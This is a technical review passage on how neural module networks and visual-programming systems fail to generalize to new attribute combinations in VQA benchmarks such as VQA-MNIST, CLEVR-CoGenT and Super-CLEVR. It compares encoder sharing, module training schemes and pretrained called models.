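The questions in SQOOP and CLOSURE combine familiar words in new ways. D'Amario and colleagues instead asked familiar questions about objects with new combinations of attributes, such as a red 7 when every 7 in training was green. Their NMNs always received the gold program and made almost no mistakes on objects like those in training. They made many more mistakes on new combinations, and the number depended largely on which sub-tasks shared an image encoder.

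### VQA-MNIST

D'Amario and colleagues built four datasets, together called VQA-MNIST, from handwritten digits. Each object is a digit from 0 to 9 in one of five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness. This gives 21 attribute values and 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 450 combinations. All answers are yes or no, in equal numbers.

In the simplest task, the image shows one object and the question is about one value, such as "Is the object green?" Another task adds a second object as a distraction. In the third, the network compares an attribute of two objects in separate images. In the fourth, it judges the relative positions of objects, as in "Is the green object left of the 2?"

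A parameter $r$ controls the bias. In each of $r$ rounds, the generator draws random combinations until all 21 values have appeared, skipping any combination that adds no value not yet seen in that round. Each round keeps at least 10 combinations, because there are ten digits, and at most 18. The training images show only 10 to 18 of the 450 combinations with $r=1$, and at least 200 with $r=20$. The number of training examples is always 210,000, so lowering $r$ reduces only their variety. None of the combinations in the 42,000 test examples occur in training.

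At $r=1$, a typical digit appears in only one or two combinations. If the only green digits are 2s and 7s, a network can answer "Is the object green?" by recognizing 2s and 7s. It will then be wrong about a red 7 and a green 4.

### Who shares weights with whom

The degree of modularity is how finely the sub-tasks are divided among separate sets of weights. D'Amario and colleagues varied it separately for the image encoder, the intermediate modules and the classifier. Each stage could have one set of weights for all sub-tasks, one for each group of similar sub-tasks, or one for each sub-task.

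For the question "Is the green object left of the 2?", the modules for "green" and "2" use the same image features if the encoder is shared. With grouped encoders, the "green" module uses features from an encoder for colours, and the "2" module uses features from an encoder for digits. With one encoder per sub-task, even the "green" and "red" modules have different encoders. The layout contains the same number of modules in all three cases.

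The Find module from the SQOOP experiments shares its weights across all words, while the Residual module has separate weights for every word. For the middle option, D'Amario and colleagues gave each group its own Find module.

| Image encoder | Intermediate modules | Classifier | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | shared | lowest |
| shared | grouped | grouped | clearly below the grouped encoders |
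| grouped | shared | shared | among the two highest |
| grouped | grouped | grouped | among the two highest |
| one per sub-task | one per sub-task | one per sub-task | clearly below the grouped encoders |

Every version had close to 100% in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on objects with the training combinations, on every task. Out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new combinations, could be very low when the training data contained few combinations, and it differed by about 15 percentage points between some versions. The results come from two random draws of combinations for each value of $r$, but the versions ranked similarly across the four tasks.

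In further comparisons, the encoder appeared to be the stage that matters most. Giving every sub-task its own encoder worked better than sharing one encoder, but worse than grouping. Separate classifiers alone did not help. When every sub-task had its own weights at all three stages, Find and Residual intermediate modules performed similarly. The number of weights cannot explain the advantage of grouping, because the version with an encoder for every sub-task has more.

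Each module with separate weights is also trained on fewer examples, so D'Amario and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with 2.1 million training examples of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations did not improve. They ran a single trial and had to stop some of the longest runs early, although the training loss had levelled off. The result agrees with the earlier counts of module functions, in which the training data does not determine the modules' outputs for an object type that never appears, however often the other types appear.

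The one-object task is more informative about modules than most accuracy tests because its layout has a single module, so no later module can make up for an error. That module's sub-task is to determine the answer to the question itself, such as "Is the object green?" A wrong answer about a green 4 therefore shows that the encoder, module and classifier together failed at the sub-task, but it doesn't show which of them relied on the digit.

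### How a shared encoder can mislead every module

D'Amario and colleagues did not establish why grouped encoders help, but one possible explanation is that a shared encoder learns from all the questions at once. If 7s are always green in training, a feature that responds to green 7s helps answer questions about both green and 7s. This feature does not separate the colour from the digit, so a module that receives only this feature will fail on a red 7 even if its own computation is sensible.

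Colour is less useful to an encoder used only for digits, because five colours alone cannot distinguish ten digits. An encoder used only for "7" could still rely on colour and size, because the 7s might be the only objects that are both green and small. This would explain why grouping works better than giving each sub-task its own encoder. However, a grouped encoder still receives the whole image and could identify digits from a mixture of colour, size and brightness. Jarvis and colleagues likewise found that partial splits don't guarantee specialization.

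NS-VQA provides the clearest evidence that image recognition alone can cause such failures. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) wrote the system's modules as ordinary Python functions, which run exactly as written and cannot learn. If a module returns the wrong objects, the list of objects that the neural networks extracted from the image must be wrong.

The system was tested on CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR with two sets of images. Models train on Condition A, where cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the colours of the two shapes. Spheres can be any colour in both conditions. The training set has 70,000 images and about 700,000 questions.

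| How the image networks learned | Accuracy, Condition A | Accuracy, Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Condition A only | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| A, then 1,000 images from B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| A, then 4,000 images from A and 1,000 from B | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| A only, with shape recognized from grey-scale images | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| original CLEVR images, with all combinations | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Yi and colleagues traced the fall in accuracy to 63.9% to the network that recognizes attributes, which had learned to infer shape from colour. Further training on Condition B alone apparently reversed this association, since accuracy on Condition A then fell to 64.9%. When they withheld colour from the network that recognizes shapes, it generalized almost perfectly without training on any images from Condition B.

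The image networks had trained on labelled attributes as well as answers. Correct labels did not prevent the shortcut because colour also predicts the shape label perfectly for cubes and cylinders in Condition A.

An NMN's encoder and modules train together, which makes the source of an error harder to find, and D'Amario and colleagues measured only answers. One could narrow down the source by fitting a simple classifier to predict shape from a trained NMN's encoder features, using labelled images from both conditions. If the classifier succeeds on held-out images from Condition B, the encoder has kept the shape information and the later stages are failing to use it.

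### A grouped encoder on CLEVR-CoGenT

To test whether the result holds for a stronger NMN, D'Amario and colleagues modified Vector-NMN, whose modules pass vectors to each other. Its encoder has two trainable layers on top of features from a pretrained network. They replaced these two layers with eight copies of the pair, one each for counting, colours, materials, shapes, sizes, spatial relations, logical operations and the initial scene. All eight copies use the same pretrained features.

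| Test | Tensor-NMN | Vector-NMN, shared encoder | Vector-NMN, grouped encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A, all questions | 97.9% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Condition B, all questions | 72.7% | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| B: name a shape | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| B: name a colour | 58% | 60% | 67% |
| B: same shape? | 91% | 89% | 79% |
| B: same size? | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| B: same material? | 74% | 74% | 84% |
| B: count | 70% | 70% | 71% |
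| B: does it exist? | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The grouped encoder raised accuracy on Condition B by 4.1 points and lowered it on Condition A by 3.6. D'Amario and colleagues attribute the loss to a trade-off, reported in earlier studies, between accuracy on familiar combinations and accuracy on new ones. The gap between the conditions shrank from 24.8 to 17.1 points, but nearly half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the familiar combinations in Condition A.

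The grouped encoder raised accuracy by 12 points on naming shapes and 7 on naming colours, but also by 13 on comparing sizes and 10 on comparing materials. Many questions about size and material pick out their objects by colour or shape, so a mistake about either can make the answer wrong. Accuracy on counting and existence questions hardly changed. The grouped encoder did not beat every model without modules on every type of question. Without receiving programs, MAC named colours correctly 68% of the time and FiLM counted correctly 73% of the time.

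### Why the network got worse at comparing shapes

With the grouped encoder, accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on naming shapes but fell from 89% to 79% on comparing them. It seems odd that the two moved in opposite directions, and that a network which names so few shapes correctly compares them so well. D'Amario and colleagues don't explain either result, but swapped shapes would explain both. A network that takes every cube for a cylinder and every cylinder for a cube names nearly all of them wrongly, but it can still tell whether two objects have the same shape because the swap affects both.

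A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the network always recognizes spheres, recognizes a cube or cylinder with probability $q$, and otherwise takes it for the other of the two. If the three shapes are equally common, its accuracy at naming shapes is

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23\,q.$$

In a comparison that involves a sphere, the network is always right. In any other, it is right if it recognizes both objects or mistakes both. If half the answers are "yes" and all pairs with the same answer are equally common, half the comparisons involve a sphere, and the accuracy is

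$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(q^2+(1-q)^2\big).$$

The table works out $q$ from each model's accuracy at naming shapes and uses it to predict the accuracy of its comparisons.

| Model | Names shapes | Implied $q$ | Predicted comparisons | Measured comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 36% | 0.04 | 96% | 97% |
| Tensor-NMN | 37% | 0.06 | 95% | 91% |
| Vector-NMN, shared encoder | 40% | 0.10 | 91% | 89% |
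| Vector-NMN, grouped encoder | 52% | 0.28 | 80% | 79% |

The predictions are close for such simple assumptions. They suggest that Vector-NMN with a shared encoder recognizes only about one in ten cubes and cylinders in Condition B. Guessing between the two shapes would get half of them right, so the network appears to infer the shape from the colour, as the image network of Yi and colleagues did.

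On this account, comparisons got worse because the grouped encoder mistook cubes and cylinders for each other less often than the shared encoder did. When a network recognizes one cube but mistakes another for a cylinder, it wrongly reports that their shapes differ. The shared encoder's 89% accuracy would then be poor evidence that its modules recognize shapes, and accuracy would have dropped to 79% because the grouped encoder recognized more shapes. The calculation relies on average accuracies, but checking which shape the network recognized for each object would settle whether this account is right.

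### Images with only two objects

D'Amario and colleagues also made SQOOP harder by changing its images. In the original, each image contains five objects, so an object appears next to many others even if the training questions pair it with only one. In the new version, each image contains only the two objects in the question, and each object always appears with the same other object in training.

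This allows an error that is less likely with the original images. If D appears only with G, the module for D can find D by marking anything that is not a G. In a test image with D and K, the module would mark both.

| Model | Five objects | Two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Tree NMN, shared module (Find) | 99.8% | 84% |
| Tree NMN, one module per word (Residual) | 99.96% | 88.5% |
| MAC | 84% | 66% |
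| FiLM | 70% | 77% |

The tree layout had been enough for almost perfect accuracy with five objects, but it was not enough here. Giving each word its own weights helped somewhat, which is consistent with weight sharing contributing to the problem. But both NMNs had a shared image encoder, and D'Amario and colleagues did not try grouped encoders in this test. The two modules also differ in internal design, so the difference of 4.5 points may not come from weight sharing alone.

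### When the program layouts are biased

Grouped encoders hurt performance in one pilot study. D'Amario and colleagues trained the modified Vector-NMN on ordinary CLEVR and tested it on CLOSURE, which has familiar objects but new program layouts.

| What the question combines | Shared encoder | Grouped encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an object described by its position | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Position relative to a matched object | 98.7% | 94.0% |
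| Comparison and matching | 98.5% | 89.8% |
| Comparison, matching and position | 98.4% | 90.2% |
| "Or" and matching | 91.5% | 70.3% |
| "Or", matching and position | 88.6% | 65.2% |
| "And", matching and position | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Mean | 94.4% | 80.6% |

D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more separate parts can form more different networks, so the networks assembled for new layouts can differ more from those used in training. Consistent with this, accuracy fell by 20 to 24 points on the three tests with "and" or "or", but by 10 points or less on the others. The modules for "and" and "or" have their own encoder, which learned only from the combinations in CLEVR, and those three tests connect them to matching relations for the first time.

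The grouped encoder had reduced performance on familiar objects in CLEVR-CoGenT by 3.6 points. A similar reduction on CLEVR may explain some of the loss, but it would not explain a drop of more than 20 points. In their slides, D'Amario and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion about the encoder to bias in the images. They chose the groups by hand and had no method for finding the best degree of modularity for a given bias.

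### Transformer modules

Transformer Module Networks (TMNs) were developed by Yamada and colleagues, who include D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix. A TMN represents the image as a sequence of 150 vectors, one for each cell of a grid, plus an extra vector that collects information for the answer. Each module receives the sequence and its word, such as "red", and passes on a changed version of the sequence. A program with ten steps uses ten modules, each with one transformer layer in the CLEVR experiments. TMN-Stack runs all the modules one after another, while TMN-Tree runs two branches separately before merging them.

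| Model | Condition B | Condition B, additional pretraining | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, receives the question | 78.9% | 87.5% | 57.4% |
| Transformer, receives the gold program | 81.7% | 88.7% | 64.5% |
| TMN-Stack | 80.6% | 86.9% | 90.9% |
| TMN-Tree | 80.1% | 86.4% | 95.4% |
| Vector-NMN | 73.2% | – | 94.4% |

Modules made a large difference on CLOSURE but almost none on the new colours of Condition B, where the transformer with the gold program did slightly better than either TMN. Yamada and colleagues note that all these models use the same image features. If those features mix colour and shape, arranging the later layers into modules does little to separate them.

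Additional pretraining of the image network on Visual Genome, a collection of labelled photographs, raised the accuracy of all four models on Condition B by 6.3 to 8.6 points, compared with at most 4.7 points on CLOSURE. The pretrained network describes regions of the image instead of grid cells, but using regions without this pretraining improved accuracy little or not at all, so the improvement seems to come from the photographs. They may show colours and shapes in combinations that Condition A lacks. The best model still got more than a tenth of the questions wrong.

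Yamada and colleagues also varied how the CLEVR sub-tasks were divided among the modules of TMN-Stack:

| Division of sub-tasks | Modules | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per sub-task | 26 | 98.0% | 90.9% |
| Groups of similar sub-tasks | 12 | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| Random groups | 12 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Assigned by position in the program | 12 | 92.2% | 68.4% |

When a module's position in the program determined its use, the same weights had to handle any sub-task, and accuracy on new layouts fell sharply. Yamada and colleagues conclude that modules must specialize, meaning that each module always handles the same sub-tasks. A module that does this may still use information those sub-tasks don't need.

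Random groups were almost as good as meaningful ones, although in one of them a single module had to name sizes, compare numbers with "less than", check whether objects exist and handle spatial relations. A fixed assignment seems to matter more here than similarity within a group. We don't know whether this also holds for image encoders and new colours, because D'Amario and colleagues tested only groups of similar sub-tasks. Going from 26 modules to 12 improved accuracy on CLOSURE. In their pilot study, too, fewer separate parts were better for new layouts.

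The advantage of modules was small on photographs. For a test called GQA-SGL, Yamada and colleagues wrote 200 questions that combine familiar expressions in new ways. TMN-Tree answered 53.7% correctly and the transformer with gold programs 52.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

They also showed the attention of individual modules, which few of these studies did. In one CLEVR image, the module for spheres attended to spheres, and the module for yellow attended to yellow spheres and a yellow cube, as one would hope. But the examples come from CLEVR and CLOSURE, whose images contain all combinations of colour and shape, so they do not show how modules trained on Condition A behave. Testing such a module would require showing it a yellow cylinder.

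### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) uses CLEVR-CoGenT to compare newer transformers with TMN-Tree and the system of Yi and colleagues. It also attributes the errors to mixed features. For example, if most spheres in training are yellow, a network may answer "yellow" when asked about the colour of any sphere.

Other tests control the bias more finely. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reserves 20% of the possible objects for testing and trains on progressively smaller selections of the rest. In one of its datasets, shape, size and material combine to make 192 different objects. Every training set has 40,000 images, so only the variety changes, as in VQA-MNIST.

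*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports results for standard image networks without modules, of the kind that often supply an NMN's features. On its CLEVR test, nearly all of them reached about 100% in-distribution, but their out-of-distribution accuracy varied enormously:

| Network, without pretraining | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Standard error |
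|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 94.3% | 5.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 65.5% | 32.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 100% | 69.6% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 33.3% | 33.3 |

Three runs would give a mean of 33.3% with a standard error of 33.3 if one was nearly perfect and the other two scored zero. If so, the same network with the same training data only sometimes learned features that work for new combinations, and its in-distribution accuracy did not indicate when it had. Pretrained versions of ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 had lower averages, 35.8% and 24.9%, but the runs varied so much that this is weak evidence that pretraining did harm.

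## Training and design choices that hold modules to their sub-tasks

A module can learn the wrong sub-task only if its design and training allow it. Earlier sections described several ways to make this less likely: a counting module that cannot use the image, words without their context, labelled boxes from GQA, and separate image encoders for groups of sub-tasks. Researchers have also trained modules separately, made layouts more regular, replaced learned modules with code, changed the training data, and used pretrained vision models. Most of these measures stop modules from adapting to each other, but few stop a module from relying on a correlation in the images.

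### Training modules one at a time

In *Design and independent training of composable and reusable neural modules* (2021), Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera trained each module separately and joined them afterwards, to try to stop modules from compensating for each other's mistakes. They used the original 2015 NMN design and a dataset of questions about photographs. In their version, `find` marks a region, `describe` answers a question about it, and `measure` answers yes/no questions.

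Nobody has labelled what `find` should output, so Castillo-Bolado and colleagues attach a small temporary network, called a surrogate gradient module, to turn the heat map into an answer. The surrogate handles the map much as the full network would, but with far fewer weights. The researchers use the error in its answers to train `find`, then discard the surrogate. They call this learning by role, because `find` learns its function from how the surrogate uses its output. Next, they store the maps that `find` produces for the whole dataset and train `describe` and `measure` on them.

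To check that the surrogate was a good guide, they trained 100 versions of `find` with random settings and excluded those for which the surrogate's answers were too uncertain. They put each of some of the remaining versions into the full network, froze it and trained the rest of the network. A version's loss with the surrogate correlated strongly (0.9) with the full network's loss.

| Version | Accuracy |
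|---|---|
| Modules trained together | 54.87% |
| Modules trained separately | 54.49% |
| Modules trained separately, with redesigned outputs | 56.66% |

Separate training thus barely reduced accuracy. The redesigned version limits each map's values to between 0 and 1 and combines maps by taking the smaller or larger value. The search for good settings was also wider for its modules, so the extra two points may have little to do with the form of their outputs.

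This version also trains the question-only part of the network first, and the visual modules then learn to correct its guesses. Learning a bias, such as that snow is usually white, helps the visual modules less because the question-only part already supplies that guess. But the guess still influences the final answer.

Training all the modules from scratch took roughly 10% longer than training them together. It takes less time if some modules already exist, but someone has to design a suitable surrogate for each module that lacks its own loss.

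Castillo-Bolado and colleagues did not compare the maps with human annotations or test the network on data with different correlations. There is little reason to expect an improvement on such data, because the surrogate also learns from answers. A `find[racket]` that marks the tennis court therefore gets the same reward from the surrogate as from the full network. `describe` then trains on these maps and can learn to name the sport from the court.

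They tested the redesigned outputs on CLEVR by training on programs with at most five operations and evaluating on longer ones. The network made fewer errors with these outputs than without them, and the difference grew with program length. However, they trained all the modules together in this experiment, so the results are evidence for limiting the outputs but not for training the modules separately.

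### Making the layouts more regular

If a network also learns its own layouts, it can use one module for different operations in different questions, so no single function would be right for that module. Vani and colleagues remove some of this freedom with iterated learning. They repeatedly replace the program generator, and irregular programs are less likely to be passed on to the new one.

On a version of SHAPES, all the networks reached perfect training accuracy in under 5,000 steps, with or without iterated learning. After that, only the networks trained with iterated learning kept improving on new types of question. Training accuracy therefore could not be used to tell which networks had learned regular programs.

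Iterated learning requires repeated training. The best results on SHAPES required new modules as well as a new generator in every round. On CLEVR, training the modules to 95% accuracy took more than a day even with gold programs, so Vani and colleagues kept the old modules. They supplied gold programs for only 100 of about 700,000 questions. On CLOSURE questions about an object's position relative to a matched object, iterated learning raised the accuracy of Tensor-NMN from 73.9% to 94.1%.

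These tests changed the form of the questions but did not link the attributes of objects. When colours and shapes are linked in the images, regular layouts probably can't help much, because iterated learning can at best recover the gold program, and the NMNs of D'Amario and colleagues failed on new combinations of attributes even though they always received that program.

### Replacing learned modules with code

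Modules written as ordinary code, like those of NS-VQA, cannot learn to do another module's sub-task. They also make it harder to get the right answer with a wrong program. Yi and colleagues observed that Johnson and colleagues' network, whose modules are learned, tended to produce long, incorrect programs that still led to the right answer. With 9,000 annotated programs for training, that network recovered only about half of the programs on test questions, while NS-VQA recovered 88% with 500 annotated programs.

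However, the system needs images with labelled objects (Yi and colleagues generated 4,000), and someone has to write a function for every operation. That is easy for CLEVR but much harder for photographs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, compared such systems under controlled changes in the data. Their images show 21 models of vehicles, such as sedans and school buses, in eight colours. They tested four main systems:

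- mDETR is a transformer without modules, pretrained on 1.3 million pairs of images and texts.
- NSCL, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, runs a program but learns what "red" or "bus" looks like from answers.
- NSVQA is the system of Yi and colleagues, whose image networks learn from labelled objects.
- P-NSVQA is a new version of NSVQA that also uses the probabilities of its image networks.

The table gives accuracy before and after each change. The first number is accuracy on test data like the training data, except in the row on rare objects, where it is accuracy on common objects.

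| Training data → changed test data | mDETR | NSCL | NSVQA | P-NSVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicles → textures and differently coloured parts | 93.4% → 79.7% | 95.1% → 76.9% | 95.2% → 73.1% | 96.8% → 79.8% |
| Questions with unnecessary details → without them | 90.4% → 66.3% | 91.2% → 90.3% | 92.8% → 92.7% | 95.7% → 95.4% |
| Some shapes, colours and materials rare → mostly rare ones | 87.5% → 60.9% | 90.2% → 60.6% | 92.5% → 75.3% | 95.9% → 82.7% |
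| Colours linked to models within a category → no link | 82.5% → 77.0% | 87.2% → 82.5% | 90.0% → 90.1% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Colours linked to whole categories → no link | 87.2% → 82.4% | 88.8% → 83.8% | 92.2% → 91.6% | 95.6% → 95.1% |

Programs protected against changes in unnecessary details, such as "behind the cyan car" in a question about the only bus. They did not protect against more complicated images, on which all three systems with programs lost at least 17 points.

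The last two rows bear most directly on biased training data. When the correlation between colour and vehicle disappeared, NSCL and mDETR each lost about five points, while NSVQA and P-NSVQA each lost less than one. This suggests that learning to recognize objects from labels rather than answers made the systems less dependent on the correlation. The evidence is limited, though, because Li and colleagues ran these experiments only once.

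They concluded that NSVQA was less robust than mDETR to changes in how colours and shapes combine. That ranking depends almost entirely on the reverse test, in which NSVQA was trained on data with no link between colour and shape. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to about 78% on data with such a link. NSVQA cannot have learned a correlation that its training data lacked, so something else must have caused the drop.

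Texture may well be the cause. Trained on the same unlinked data, NSVQA scored 79.7% when adding textures was the only change, and the other systems' scores in these two tests also differ by less than a point. If the datasets with linked colours also had textured vehicles, the test images in the last two rows were slightly easier to recognize than the training images. This would hide some of the harm from the correlation, probably only about a point, judging by how systems trained on textured vehicles did on plain ones.

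P-NSVQA improves on NSVQA by keeping the image network's doubts. It gives each object $k$ a probability $p_k$ of being the one that the question refers to. This starts at 1, and a step such as "keep the red things" multiplies it by the probability that the object is red:

$$p_k\leftarrow p_k\,P_k(\text{red})$$

Suppose a scene contains one bus, and the network gives it a probability of 0.45 of being a bus and 0.55 of being a truck. NSVQA records a truck, so it cannot find the bus that the question is about. P-NSVQA chooses the object most likely to be a bus and can still answer correctly. This helps only when the network's probabilities are spread across classes, and a network that has learned to infer shape from colour may give the wrong shape a very high probability.

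On photographs from GQA, the systems with labelled image networks did much worse. NSVQA and P-NSVQA answered about 40% of the questions correctly, NSCL 56.1% and mDETR 61.7%. After Li and colleagues removed all unnecessary details from the questions, mDETR's accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points and NSCL's by only 2.6, which put NSCL ahead. NSVQA's accuracy fell by 7.0 points and remained far below both.

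### Why correct labels can teach the wrong sub-task

The results on linked colours seem to conflict with those on CLEVR-CoGenT, where the same kind of image network learned to infer shape from colour. Both networks trained on correct labels, but the results probably differ because the two sets of labels required different things.

In CLEVR-CoGenT's training images, a network can distinguish cubes from cylinders by colour alone. Super-CLEVR has 21 types of vehicle but only eight colours, so colour alone is not enough to identify every type. If all types of car have the same distribution of colours, a network cannot use colour to distinguish a sedan from a minivan. It has to learn shape to get the labels right.

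In the earlier count of module functions, 729 sets fitted the training data when the questions were biased, and labelling the correct output of every module on every image would leave only one. When the images were biased, 256 sets fitted, and all of them would also match the labels because they are already right about both types of object in those images.

Labels for module outputs can therefore correct the effects of biased questions, but not those of biased images. Correcting the effects of biased images requires training data with objects that separate the linked attributes, such as red spheres. Module outputs on these objects may not need labels, since answers alone can be enough if the questions are varied.

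Yi and colleagues also tested networks with learned modules. They took networks already trained on Condition A of CLEVR-CoGenT and trained them further on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from Condition B. *Transparency by Design* supplied one of the NMNs.

| Model | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues' NMN | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
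| NMN from *Transparency by Design* | 98.8% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 96.9% |

Johnson and colleagues' NMN gained 19 points on Condition B but lost 20 on Condition A. The new data has its own correlation, which the network seems to have learned in place of the old one. NS-VQA showed the same trade-off until its training included images from both conditions. The NMN from *Transparency by Design* remained accurate on both. The reason is unclear, but it may have helped that its modules pass each other heat maps instead of large feature tensors.

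NS-VQA was easier to repair because it is divided into parts. Yi and colleagues retrained only the network that recognizes attributes, since the errors did not come from the programs or Python functions, and they needed no new questions to do so.

This remedy and hiding colour from the shape network both worked, but both require someone to know which attributes are linked. With rendered objects, researchers can then produce the missing combinations, but photographs of those combinations may be hard to find. Hiding an attribute doesn't help if the sub-task needs it.

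### Programs that call pretrained models

Since 2023, many systems have used a language model to write a program for each question and existing vision models to carry out the program's steps. In VisProg, a program might locate a laptop, crop the image around it, use a question-answering model to check whether the laptop is plastic, and combine the result with others. ViperGPT's programs call similar tools.

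Each model receives only the part of the question that the program passes to it, but the model's own training determines how it responds. This design also limits flexibility. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) points out that VisProg needs a new module for every new type of question.

*Visual Programming* (2022), the original VisProg study, inspected the steps for about 100 examples per task. Wrong programs were the main cause of errors on GQA, affecting 16% of the examples. On NLVR2, by contrast, the study estimated that a better question-answering model could raise accuracy by up to 24%. The 2025 inspection described earlier found very few wrong programs, so most of the remaining errors came from the vision models.

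Some checks catch only faulty code. *PropTest* (2024) generates tests of whether a program returns the right type of data and the right kind of answer. If a model answers "no" to a yes/no question about a plastic laptop, the answer passes such a test even if it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested ViperGPT with programs they had found to be correct, so any errors had to arise when the programs ran. In one task, a system must say whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The table compares ViperGPT with a vision-language model fine-tuned on answers and with VLC, which applies the rule exactly.

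| System | Original objects | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 96.6% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Vision-language model, fine-tuned on answers | 99.97% | 79.8% | 72.9% |
| VLC | 96.0% | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| VLC, fine-tuned on object labels | 100% | 98.1% | 80.6% |

ViperGPT's accuracy fell to about 50%, although its program was the same for every image. This may be because the program searched only for the three shapes and three colours listed in the question, not because the vision models failed to detect the objects. If the program found no objects, the rule would hold trivially and the answer would be "yes" every time. The two almost identical scores fit this explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not report what the program's calls returned.

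They did look at the detector's output in other tests. When the task was to add two three-digit numbers, ViperGPT scored only 19.7%, and in the example images the detector had failed to separate the digits. The detector found the objects correctly in examples from the other two tasks. The three images shown per task are enough to identify a likely cause but not to measure how often each call is right.

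ViperGPT's accuracy also depended heavily on the vision-language model that its programs call. When Chen and colleagues replaced that model, accuracy on the original objects fell from 96.6% to 50.4%, so a correct program does not guarantee a correct answer even on familiar images. ViperGPT was also slower, taking about an hour for the test images in this task, compared with seven and a half minutes for VLC and 50 seconds for the fine-tuned model.

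In VLC's results, fine-tuning on labelled objects almost eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by new colours, but accuracy with new shapes was still only 80.6%. These tests used colours and shapes that were absent from the fine-tuning data, not new combinations of familiar ones.

### Training the called models on final answers

Some researchers have started to train the called models on the whole task again. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* does this with a method called EVPG. Normally, VisProg keeps only the most likely result of each step, which blocks the gradient. EVPG keeps the probabilities of all the results. If $k$ runs over the regions where the laptop might be, the probability of the answer $a$ is

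$$P(a)=\sum_k P(a\mid \text{region }k)\,P(\text{region }k).$$

The loss on the final answer can then train both the detector and the question-answering model.

With the question-answering model BLIP, this raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA, from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2 and from 44.9% to 64.9% on Open Images. In a manual check of 100 examples per dataset, errors caused by the vision models fell by 6, 7 and 24 percentage points.

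But EVPG also restores some of the freedom that separate pretraining had removed. For "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?", let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the laptop and the chair are plastic. The program computes

$$P(\text{yes})=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If the correct answer is "yes", training raises both probabilities, even if only the chair is plastic. This question's label does not correct the error, though other questions may.

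In one experiment, researchers deliberately replaced modules or their inputs in half of the training programs, so that many calls no longer matched the question. Accuracy on GQA still rose by 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 when the programs were undamaged. The researchers interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the models learned to give the right final answer to the wrong intermediate question. The undamaged half of the programs may, however, explain most of the gain.

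Training on GQA with this method raised accuracy on a different dataset, Open Images, by 4.1 points, compared with 1.7 points for a vision-language model trained on the same data without programs. The answers to intermediate questions therefore probably improved somewhat. A direct test would compare these answers with human labels before and after training, including in cases where the final answer was already right.

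*VisualCoding* (2026) restricts when a program's answer is used. The system writes programs from basic operations on colour, geometry and image regions, tries them on training examples and revises them. It also fits a rule for recognizing the inputs on which each program works. On a new image, it uses a program's answer only if the output is valid and the input satisfies that program's rule. Code that calculates colour from pixel values cannot learn to rely on shape. But the rule comes from the training examples, so if a program works on them only because of a correlation, the rule may still accept it.

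### What nobody has measured about the called models

The available studies show that pretrained models called as modules often make mistakes, but they provide little evidence on whether correlations in the models' own training data cause those mistakes. The photographs used for pretraining surely contain such correlations. For example, most bananas in them are yellow, so a model asked for the colour of a green banana might answer "yellow".

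CLEVR-CoGenT would be a poor test here, because pretrained models have not learned only from Condition A. Counterfactual image pairs would be better, such as two images of the same kitchen, one with a green banana and the other with a yellow one. Researchers could run the same program on both images and compare the result of every call with the known contents. This would show which call had failed, for example if the detector missed the green banana or the question-answering model called it yellow. No published study seems to have done this for a complete system such as VisProg or ViperGPT.
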